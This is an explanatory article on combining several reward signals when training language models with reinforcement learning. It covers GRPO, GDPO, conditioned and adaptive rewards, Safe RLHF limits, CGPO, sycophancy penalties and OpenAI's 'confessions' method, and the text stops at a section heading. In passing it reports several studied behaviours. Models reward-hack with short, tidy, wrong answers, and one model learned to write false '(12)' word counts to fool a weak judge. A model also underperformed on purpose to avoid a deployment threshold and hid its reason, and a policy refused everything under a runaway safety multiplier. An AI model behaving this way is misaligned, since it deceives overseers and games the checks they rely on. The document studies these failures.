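Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem. A is correct but long, B and C are short but wrong, and D is long and wrong. Correctness and brevity are worth 1 point each. The last three columns give each answer's advantage under three ways of combining the rewards, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add | Pay for brevity only if correct |
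|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 | −0.50 |

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them. A, B and C all have a total reward of 1, so training reinforces the correct long answer only as much as each wrong short one. Because there are two wrong short answers, they get most of the reinforcement.

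Normalising each reward before adding them gives A the highest score, because correct answers are rarer in this group than short ones. But B and C still gain, and together they gain more than A.

If brevity counts only for correct answers, only A scores any points, and the three wrong answers fall below the group's average. This group then gives no reward for brevity, because no answer is both correct and short. If D had been both, it would have scored 2 and earned the highest advantage, with A second.

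Halving the weight on brevity would also help here. The totals become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. But if A had been wrong too, all four answers would have the same correctness score, so B and C would get +0.87 and the others −0.87. These advantages are the same for any positive weight on brevity, because the normalisation cancels the weight, just as it cancelled the size of the error penalty. GRPO therefore rewards brevity at full strength on problems that the policy never solves, however small the weight on brevity is.

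### Normalising each reward first

 In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, proposed normalising each reward within the group before adding, as in the column headed "Normalise each, then add". They call the method group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, or GDPO. For reward $i$ and answer $j$,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}_i}{\text{std}_i} \qquad\qquad A_j = \sum_i w_i A_{ij} \qquad\qquad \hat A_j = \frac{A_j - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

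The mean and standard deviation in the first formula come from the answers to one prompt, while those in the last formula come from all the prompts in the training batch. The last step keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. When the researchers left it out, training occasionally failed.

The GDPO paper's simplest example has two answers, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first answer fails both checks and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer passes both. In that case GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before normalizing across the batch, so passing both checks earns more reinforcement than passing one.

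Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for continuous scores in *BalCapRLa*. With the other answers fixed, an answer's advantage in GRPO depends only on its total score, so two answers that reach the same total in different ways get the same advantage. If the weights express the developer's priorities, answers with equal totals should count equally.

GDPO also introduces a bias toward whichever success is rarer. Swapping the two columns of scores in the four-answer example makes two answers correct but long and one wrong but short. The short, wrong answer then gets 0.63, and the correct ones get 0.37 each.

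Rare failures have an even larger effect. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one answer, which is correct, is too long. With equal weights, GDPO gives that answer 0.97 for being correct and −3.75 for being long, or −2.78 in total before the batch step. A short wrong answer gets −0.72. Adding the rewards before normalizing would have given both answers −0.85.

GDPO has usually done better than adding the signals before normalizing them. In the tool-calling experiments, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO, which had helped He and colleagues with their error penalty, left the smaller model with no correctly formatted answers at all. The likely reason is that correctness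 differences could be six times as large as format differences.

Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. Their rewards covered accuracy, coverage of a reference description, and language quality. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training on the sum of the rewards, and 52.0 after training with each reward normalised separately. But both runs weighted the rewards equally. Separate normalisation works partly by changing how much influence each reward has, so a sum with better weights might have closed some of the gap.

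Verma reports four failed attempts to use a similar method on a search agent. The rewards were correlated, and giving each the same spread diluted the correctness signal. These were small runs of Verma's own variant, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself, but the dilution follows from the formula.

### When the weights themselves fail

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum of the format and length rewards must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

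A short, tidy, wrong answer earned two of the three points, and such answers soon dominated the policy's output. This made recovery harder because fewer groups of eight answers would include a correct one. If every problem were equally difficult, the share of groups with at least one correct answer would have fallen from 91% to 53%. The researchers call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because the fault lies in how the rewards are added, not in what each one measures.

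One remedy is to give correctness more weight. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. The trained model did better than with equal weights, but its accuracy was still 10 percentage points below the untrained model's. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets the easy format and length requirements scores 1.5, the same as a correct answer that meets neither.

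Giving one quality more weight in the score can also fail to improve it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. They scored each diagram on its syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, and compared equal weights with schemes that gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others. Equal weights consistently did better. Tripling a quality's relative weight didn't improve that quality, and sometimes the model collapsed into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams.

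This may be because the three qualities compete. The readability score favours small, simple diagrams, while a faithful diagram may need more detail. The result makes equal weights a sensible starting point when the scores have similar ranges, as these did, but Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows that equal weights can still cause problems.

### What no set of weights can express

Some preferences are impossible to write as a weighted sum. Suppose a developer wants brevity to count for correct answers and not at all for wrong ones. If correctness is worth 1 point and brevity $w$, the four possible answers score:

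- correct and short: $1 + w$
- correct and long: $1$
- wrong and short: $w$
- wrong and long: $0$

The two wrong answers score the same only if $w$ is zero, but then the two correct answers also score the same. A weighted sum adds the same amount for brevity regardless of the answer's other qualities.

Sometimes no choice of weights gives a compromise the highest total, even though no alternative beats the compromise on every quality. Suppose a policy can write a thorough answer that scores 1 for detail and 0 for brevity, a terse one that scores 0 for detail and 1 for brevity, or a balanced one that scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to one, the balanced answer always totals 0.45, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5.

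Stronger training makes this worse. If the three answers start out equally likely and the weights are equal, the exponential formula reduces the balanced answer's share from 33% to 23% at $\beta = 10$ and to 4% at $\beta = 50$. The policy then gives about half of its users a thorough answer and the other half a terse one, yet its average scores on both qualities are close to 0.5, slightly better than the balanced answer's. Making the weights slightly unequal doesn't fix this, because strong training then favours one extreme.

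A reward that isn't a sum can rank the balanced answer highest. For instance, if the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced answer gets 0.45 and the others get 0. Another option is to maximise one quality while setting a limit on another, using a multiplier that is adjusted during training.

### Paying for one quality only if another is present

A conditioned reward addresses the first problem directly. It pays signal $k$ only if a more important signal $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

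$$\tilde r_k = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that tended to write very long answers. They trained it for 500 steps with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The results below are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

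| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods almost eliminated long answers and lost accuracy. Conditioning the reward let the model write long answers more often, and with GDPO its accuracy ended higher than it started. The 2024 competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points and the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. On MATH, an easier benchmark, all five versions scored between 93.2% and 94.1%.

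The researchers had first tried lowering the weight on the ordinary length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to brevity being easier to learn than mathematics, since the policy learned to be brief within about 100 steps but improved at mathematics slowly.

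A simple calculation shows why the response might be so abrupt. Ignoring normalisation, suppose a short answer has probability $p_s$ of being correct and a long one has probability $p_l$. The short answer's average reward is $p_s + w$ and the long one's is $p_l$, so the long answer scores higher on average only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than $w$. It would have to add more than 50 percentage points at $w = 0.5$, which few questions allow, and more than 25 at $w = 0.25$.

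With the conditioned reward, the short answer has an expected reward of $p_s(1 + w)$, so a long answer does better only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than $1 + w$. At $w = 1$, it does better on a hard question where length raises that chance from 10% to 25%, but not on an easy question where the chance rises from 90% to 95%. This fits the results, in which the model trained with GDPO and the conditioned reward exceeded the limit on 12.3% of AIME answers but only 1.4% of MATH answers. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward also had a steadier effect.

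The condition can also be length. Ye and colleagues gave the model a language-quality reward only if its image description was between half and twice the length of a reference description. Without any length control, the model's descriptions became nearly 40% shorter than before training, perhaps because a short description contains fewer mistakes. An upper limit alone didn't prevent this, but adding the lower limit did, and the score for correctness and completeness rose from about 39 to 52.

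A condition can also open gradually. Verma's search agent had collected points for good behaviour while its accuracy fell, and doubling the length limit hadn't stopped the decline from recurring. Verma then multiplied the behaviour rewards by a factor that grows with $F$, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answer matches the reference:

$$R = F + \frac{F}{1 + e^{-F}} \times (\text{behaviour rewards and penalties})$$

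The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that using this factor stopped the exploitation. Because it rises gradually, partly correct answers still earn some credit for behaviour, which a strict pass-or-fail condition would deny them.

Conditioning has three limitations that a designer should check for:

- **The condition must be met often enough.** If almost no answer is correct, the conditioned signal is almost always zero and teaches nothing. Easier problems or more fine-tuning may have to come first.
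- **Failed answers escape the penalties too.** Verma's factor also shrinks the penalties for repeated searches and malformed tool calls, so the agent has little reason to behave well on questions it can't answer.
- **Some signals should apply regardless.** A wrong answer can still be dangerous, so a safety score shouldn't depend on correctness. It makes more sense to pay for helpfulness only if the answer is safe.

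Leaving a signal unconditioned can also reduce performance on the main objective. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, the main reward was the share of tests passed, and a length reward applied only to programs that passed all of them. They then added a reward for any program that ran without errors, even if it failed tests. With GDPO, errors became rarer on all four benchmarks, but the share of tests passed fell slightly on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, that share rose on three of the four.

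### Letting the weights change during training

Yuan and colleagues kept the weighted sum but recalculated its weights as training progressed. For each signal, their method tracks a running average score $\mu_i$, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its latest change $\Delta_i$. From these it computes three factors:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big) \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

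Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$, and softplus$(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ turns any number into a positive one. $S_i$ is large when a signal lags behind the others, $V_i$ when its scores vary a lot, and $P_i$ when it is stagnant or getting worse. The constants $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the method responds. With $K$ signals, the new weights are

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

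Suppose accuracy, format and length are all pass-or-fail rewards, with steady averages of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9. With the paper's default constants (5, 5 and 1), accuracy gets a weight of 2.67 and the other two get 0.17 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then scores 0.33, while a long, badly formatted correct answer scores 2.67.

The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on three maths benchmarks, out of 100.

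| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights favouring accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights recovered the lost accuracy and raised it to nearly 5 points above the untrained model's. Part of that gain came from giving up format and length compliance, which were each about 24 points lower than with equal fixed weights. Equal fixed weights have the higher unweighted average across the three columns, 75.4 to 66.7. Most developers would still prefer the more accurate model, but that preference depends on valuing accuracy more than format and length compliance.

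The sacrifice isn't always necessary. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 18.6 while format and length compliance stayed around 97. The method also helped when the researchers trained models to answer questions with citations, raising one 8-billion-parameter model's average of correctness and citation quality from 59.2 to 75.6. On general chat, the method gained only about half a point. The three rewards there were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and their scores rose and fell together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

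Adaptive weighting assumes that a low-scoring signal has been neglected, but the score may be low because the signal is noisy or the model lacks the skill. The same answer can also earn different total rewards at different steps, so totals don't have a fixed meaning. Results also depend on the exact weighting rule and its constants. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a simpler method that raised the weights of low-scoring signals reached only 43.5% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' own method ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% as they varied its constants, and the lowest result was slightly worse than no training.

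The gains from GDPO and adaptive weighting also don't simply add up. GDPO reached 52.5% accuracy with equal fixed weights, compared with 37.5% for GRPO, but with adaptive weights it reached 57.2%, below GRPO's 60.7%.

### Dropping answers that the rewards disagree about

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, a team at Alibaba, start from GDPO's separate advantages. If an answer's advantage is positive on one reward and negative on another, the two partly cancel when added. The researchers regard such answers as unreliable guides and leave them out of the update. Their strict rule drops every answer with advantages of opposite sign. A softer rule keeps an answer only if

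$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_{ij}\right|}{\sum_i \left|w_i A_{ij}\right|} > \tau$$

The ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel completely. The researchers tested thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.8. They also shrank each prompt's whole update in proportion to the share of its answers they dropped.

In the four-answer example, filtering drops the only correct answer, A. It has an advantage of 1.50 for correctness and −0.87 for brevity, which gives a ratio of 0.27. B and C have the same ratio. Either rule drops all three and keeps only D, the long wrong answer, which has a negative advantage on both rewards. The policy learns to avoid D but learns nothing from A. Filtering should work better once many answers do well on every reward, because it keeps those answers.

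The same concern applies to safety. A helpful but harmful answer scores high on the helpfulness reward and low on the safety reward, so the strict rule removes it from the update, even though the developer may want training to make it less likely.

The measured gains from strict filtering are small. With two rewards for tool calling, it improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the better of GRPO and GDPO on three models. The filtered method's standard deviation between runs was 1.6 to 5.0 points, larger than the gain on every model. On conversations, filtering improved the average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but training and testing used the same reward models, so over-optimisation could explain the improvement.

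Their experiments also compared GDPO with GRPO. With two rewards, GDPO was slightly less accurate on two of the three models. With a third reward, for format, it was ahead on all three, by 0.1 to 7.6 points. Separate normalisation may therefore be more useful as the number of signals grows, although the runs varied too much to be sure.

### Choosing a method

A plain weighted sum is the easiest to understand, and a given total means the same thing throughout training. It suits signals that should trade off at a constant rate and have similar spreads. The developer should still list the best-scoring combinations of passes and failures before training. If a wrong answer can tie with a correct one by meeting all the easy requirements, the developer needs to change the weights or combine the signals another way.

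When one quality is worthless without another, it is better to condition the reward, so that the first quality earns reward only when the second is present. This builds the priority directly into the reward. Conditioning also has the most consistent support among the alternatives, including the earlier experiments in which brevity counted only for correct answers. The main risk is that the starting model may meet the condition too rarely to learn from the reward.

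GDPO is worth trying when several signals matter about equally but have very different ranges or spreads. It works well with conditioning, which reduces its tendency to penalize a rare long answer more than a wrong one. In the earlier group of 16, rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct raises the long correct answer's advantage from −2.78 to +0.11, while a short wrong answer gets −1.82.

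Adaptive weights make sense when scores on one important signal keep lagging and no fixed weights have worked. Before using them, the developer should decide how much compliance on the other signals to give up, since the method doesn't set that limit. The evidence for filtering is the weakest, and filtering is hard to justify while good answers still tend to fail at least one check.

If users or products have different priorities, a single total score may be unsuitable however carefully the developer builds it. The developer can instead train separate policies and merge them later, which postpones the decision about how to balance the signals.

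## Limits and separate scoring in place of weights

When reward signals are combined with fixed weights, a large enough gain on one can offset any loss on another. A policy can make up for a riskier answer by being more helpful, and it earns more reward for making an already safe answer more cautious. Developers often want an answer that is safe enough and, beyond that, as helpful as possible. They can express this by setting a limit on the safety signal and training the policy to maximise helpfulness within that limit.

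### Llama 2's safety threshold

Meta used an early rule of this kind. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness ($R_h$) and one for safety ($R_s$), which the developers combined as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta used only the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers. For all other prompts, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score fell below 0.15. It then standardised the resulting scores to balance them with the KL penalty.

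The rule resembles a conditioned reward, but replacing one score with another has side effects. On a flagged prompt, a careful answer and a flat refusal receive the same reward if the safety model scores them equally, so the reward does not discourage refusing. On an unflagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, which is higher than the 0.05 that a safe answer receives if its helpfulness score is 0.05.

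The threshold also missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The other 45% scored above it, and on an unflagged prompt such an answer would receive its full helpfulness score.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) limits the policy's average harmfulness. Raters judged which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also labelled an answer harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories. Pairs of raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

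An ordinary reward model $R$ was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $C$ on the harm rankings and labels. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a limit on its score would be meaningless. The harm labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, because training on them pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. A cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that the answer is harmless.

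With $c$ as the limit, the policy has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le c$$

Training handles the limit by maximising $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is a multiplier that changes as training proceeds:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - c)$$

The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the speed. In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used $c = -3$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 1. With those settings and some invented average costs, three updates look like this:

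| Update | Average cost | Amount over the limit | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

For example, an answer might be 2 points more helpful than the alternative but have a cost score 1.7 points higher. With a multiplier of 1, it scores 0.3 higher overall, so training favours it. After the multiplier's first update, it scores 0.08 lower, so training favours the alternative.

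At each step, the policy trains on a weighted sum, and the multiplier is a weight adjusted during training. In the idealised problem with a KL penalty, a developer who knew the final multiplier could use it as a fixed weight from the start and get the same policy. A limit on an average therefore can't express a preference that no weighted sum can express, such as rewarding brevity only in correct answers. It does let the developer specify a result without having to choose the weight that produces it.

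Dai and colleagues compared this limit with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still found smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of answers that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the limit alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

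### Averages, guarantees and stability

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. For example, if 90% of its answers have a cost of −4 and the harmful 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3, which meets the limit. Dai and colleagues originally formulated the limit for every answer, but changed it to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter version.

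Later methods try to close this gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and its own method requires the model to meet that limit with high confidence. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which describes RAD, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

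Updating the multiplier and the policy at the same time can also make training unstable. In the third row of the table, the average cost is already below the limit, but the multiplier is still well above its starting value, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious than the developer asked. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than standard RLHF for this reason. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit.

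*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes how training updates them. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over a training run approaches the solution. Developers release the last policy, so the change is meant to guarantee that the last policy approaches it too.

Fixed weights avoid these problems and remain in use. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models on a safety reward that is a plain sum of four components, including consistency and usefulness. Among several ratios tried for three of the components, equal weights gave the best results on two tests of resistance to harmful requests.

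### Stopping where a proxy stops working

A limit can also guard against over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a proxy for true quality.

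When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value when quality peaks its proxy point. A developer with a single reward could stop training there, but two rewards may reach their proxy points at different times. The points also shift when the rewards are correlated. Limits based on both rewards together worked better than limits measured one reward at a time.

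The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward had its own multiplier, which could become negative so that training lowered a reward that had overshot. This gave better quality than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number the researchers used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when both models trained three times as long.

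A more obvious approach, maximising the sum of the rewards while keeping each one below its proxy point, performed worse. The researchers think its training was less stable. Setting the limits 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

To find these limits, the developer must measure true quality at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a version that adjusts the limits during a single run of twice the usual length, though in one example it settled on limits that were only locally optimal. The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and had to change how it bounded the multipliers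 because they stayed high for too long after the policy met its limits.

### Checking each answer

Meta later applied limits to individual answers. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), which uses a "mixture of judges". Some judges are rule-based programs, which might check the final number in a calculation, and others are language models, which might check for false claims.

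*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which builds on CGPO, defines each constraint as a set of acceptable answers to each prompt, and an answer is feasible only if it belongs to every set. Training maximises the reward subject to these constraints and a cap on the KL divergence. The judges assess each answer separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't make up for a harmful answer to another, as it could if the limit applied to the average across answers.

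Meta tested CGPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five tasks: general conversation, instruction following, mathematical and coding reasoning, engagement, and safety (Hecate He, *Scaling Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2024). The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that CGPO improved on standard RLHF by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, which has harder technical questions. AI judges score both benchmarks, so some of the gain could reflect the judges' preferences. Training with CGPO also takes more compute because it runs several reward models and judges.

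Requiring an answer to satisfy every judge gets stricter as the number of judges grows. If an answer has an independent 80% chance of satisfying each judge, it has a 33% chance of satisfying all five judges and an 11% chance of satisfying all ten. Rubrics that give a reward only when an answer meets every criterion have the same problem.

### A penalty that keeps sycophancy from growing

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the multiplier, so training doesn't have to search for it. Their limit is that on any prompt conveying a false belief, the trained model may not endorse the belief more often than the starting model did. Of the many policies that satisfy this limit, Shapira and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce.

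They prove that a developer can obtain this policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief. For prompt $x$, the penalty is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ for endorsing answers and $m_0$ is the average for correcting answers, both from the covariance rule. The penalty is zero if ordinary training wouldn't increase endorsement.

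When all endorsing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, the penalty is the difference between the two scores. If endorsing answers score 0.25 higher, the penalty is 0.25 at any optimisation pressure. Otherwise, it depends on the pressure. In the earlier example where a few endorsing answers got very high rewards, the penalty is zero at $\beta = 0.5$ but 1.70 at $\beta = 2$. A developer who set the penalty from average scores would have added no penalty in that example.

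The penalty changes as little as possible, leaving relative probabilities within the endorsing answers, and within the correcting ones, exactly as ordinary training would. In the example, it brings endorsement at $\beta = 2$ back to its starting rate, but nearly all the remaining endorsements are the few answers with very high rewards. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

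The formula penalises the model only for endorsing false beliefs, so it avoids punishing agreement with users who are right, which was the problem with editing reward models. To apply it, a developer needs a detector that recognises endorsement and a set of training prompts for which someone has already established whether the beliefs they convey are true.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that limits the average endorsement rate. Endorsement can still rise on some prompts under this limit. Suppose two prompts both start at 30% endorsement and $\beta = 2$. Endorsement raises the reward by 0.5 on the first prompt and doesn't change it on the second. A shared penalty of about 0.28 keeps the average at 30%, but endorsement rises to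 40% on the first prompt and falls to 20% on the second.

The detector may be the hardest part. An answer can support a false belief through selective framing without stating it, and a policy trained against a detector may learn the kinds of endorsement the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. They haven't trained a model with their own minimal penalty, so we don't know whether that penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

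### Rewarding honesty separately

Some signals conflict because they score the same output. A model that gains reward by cheating on a test would lose that reward if it admitted the cheating in the same answer. OpenAI's "confessions" method avoids this conflict by scoring a second output separately. After its main answer, the model writes a report in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it complied with each, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it can reduce the reward for the main answer (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*).

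An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model has cheated to pass a test and earned 1 point. It then reports whether it cheated, and earns another point if a judge accepts the report as honest. The judge accepts a truthful admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. With separate rewards, admitting earns 1.9 points on average and denying earns 1.5, so the model does better by being honest. If the model lost its first point for admitting, it would average only 0.9 and do better by denying.

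The confession judge can make mistakes, as the example assumes, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will still usually be the easiest way to earn the reward. A model may struggle to solve a programming problem, but if it cheated, it can easily point to the evidence. A judge can also check one specific admission more easily than it can search an entire answer for faults.

One test of this used a deliberately weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, while the confessions' accuracy in reporting those failures rose to nearly 100%.

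Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of bad behaviour that the training hadn't covered. When the model had behaved badly, its confessions after training were much more likely to report that it had failed a specific instruction, while those from before training more often expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference to the confessions when the model had behaved well.

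Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which measured whether models deliberately underperform. The model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. The researchers consider most of these cases borderline. Models were also less likely to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose, because a model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise.

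OpenAI compared confessions, as evidence, with the reasoning a model writes before answering. Monitors that read confessions often did worse than those that read the reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. Many of the tests were about whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning. However, a model may answer the confession's questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

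The judge needs no correct answers to compare against, so developers can add confessions to all their reinforcement learning tasks. But confessions only reveal bad behaviour. The cheating answer keeps its reward, so training continues to reinforce it until someone corrects the main signal. If developers corrected it by automatically withholding reward from answers whose confessions admitted cheating, the model would again lose reward for admitting it.

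### Faulty measures and badly chosen limits

A limit is only as reliable as the measurement it applies to. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as harmful or harmless in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. If a policy learns to write harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe, the measured cost falls below the limit and the multiplier falls too, so training penalizes harm less when it should penalize it more.

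A fixed weight relies on the same faulty cost model as a limit, but it keeps rewarding lower measured costs however low they already are. This gives the policy a constant incentive to produce answers whose costs the cost model underestimates. A limit weakens this incentive once the policy has met it. Neither approach can reveal the cost model's errors, so the human labels on Safe RLHF's final answers are better evidence than its cost scores.

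Someone also has to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues set it by hand, lowering it from 0 to −3 after the first round, and also adjusted the multiplier's starting value and speed. A limit such as "at most one harmful answer in a hundred" is easier to discuss and check than a weight of 1.3. But their limit is on average cost, and developers need a sample of labelled answers to find out what harm rate a cost of −3 corresponds to.

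A limit that the policy can't meet is particularly risky because the multiplier keeps growing, and in Safe RLHF's formula it grows faster as it gets larger. With the third-round settings, if the average cost stays 1 point above the limit, the multiplier reaches 1.6 after 10 updates, 4.4 after 20 and 176 after 27. By then helpfulness has less than 1% of the total weight, and a policy that refuses everything would score well. Developers can cap the multiplier, but they should first check how often the starting model's answers already meet the limit.

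## One mixed training run, successive stages or separate specialists

Weights, conditions and limits determine how several signals combine on a single answer. Developers of general-purpose models also have to decide which signals to train on at the same time, since a maths checker, a software test suite and a judge of conversation mostly score answers to different prompts. They can train on all the tasks in one run, train on them in successive stages, or train a specialist for each and then merge the specialists. NVIDIA, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have published enough about their methods to compare these arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their current pipelines to tell which arrangement they use.

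### All the tasks in one run

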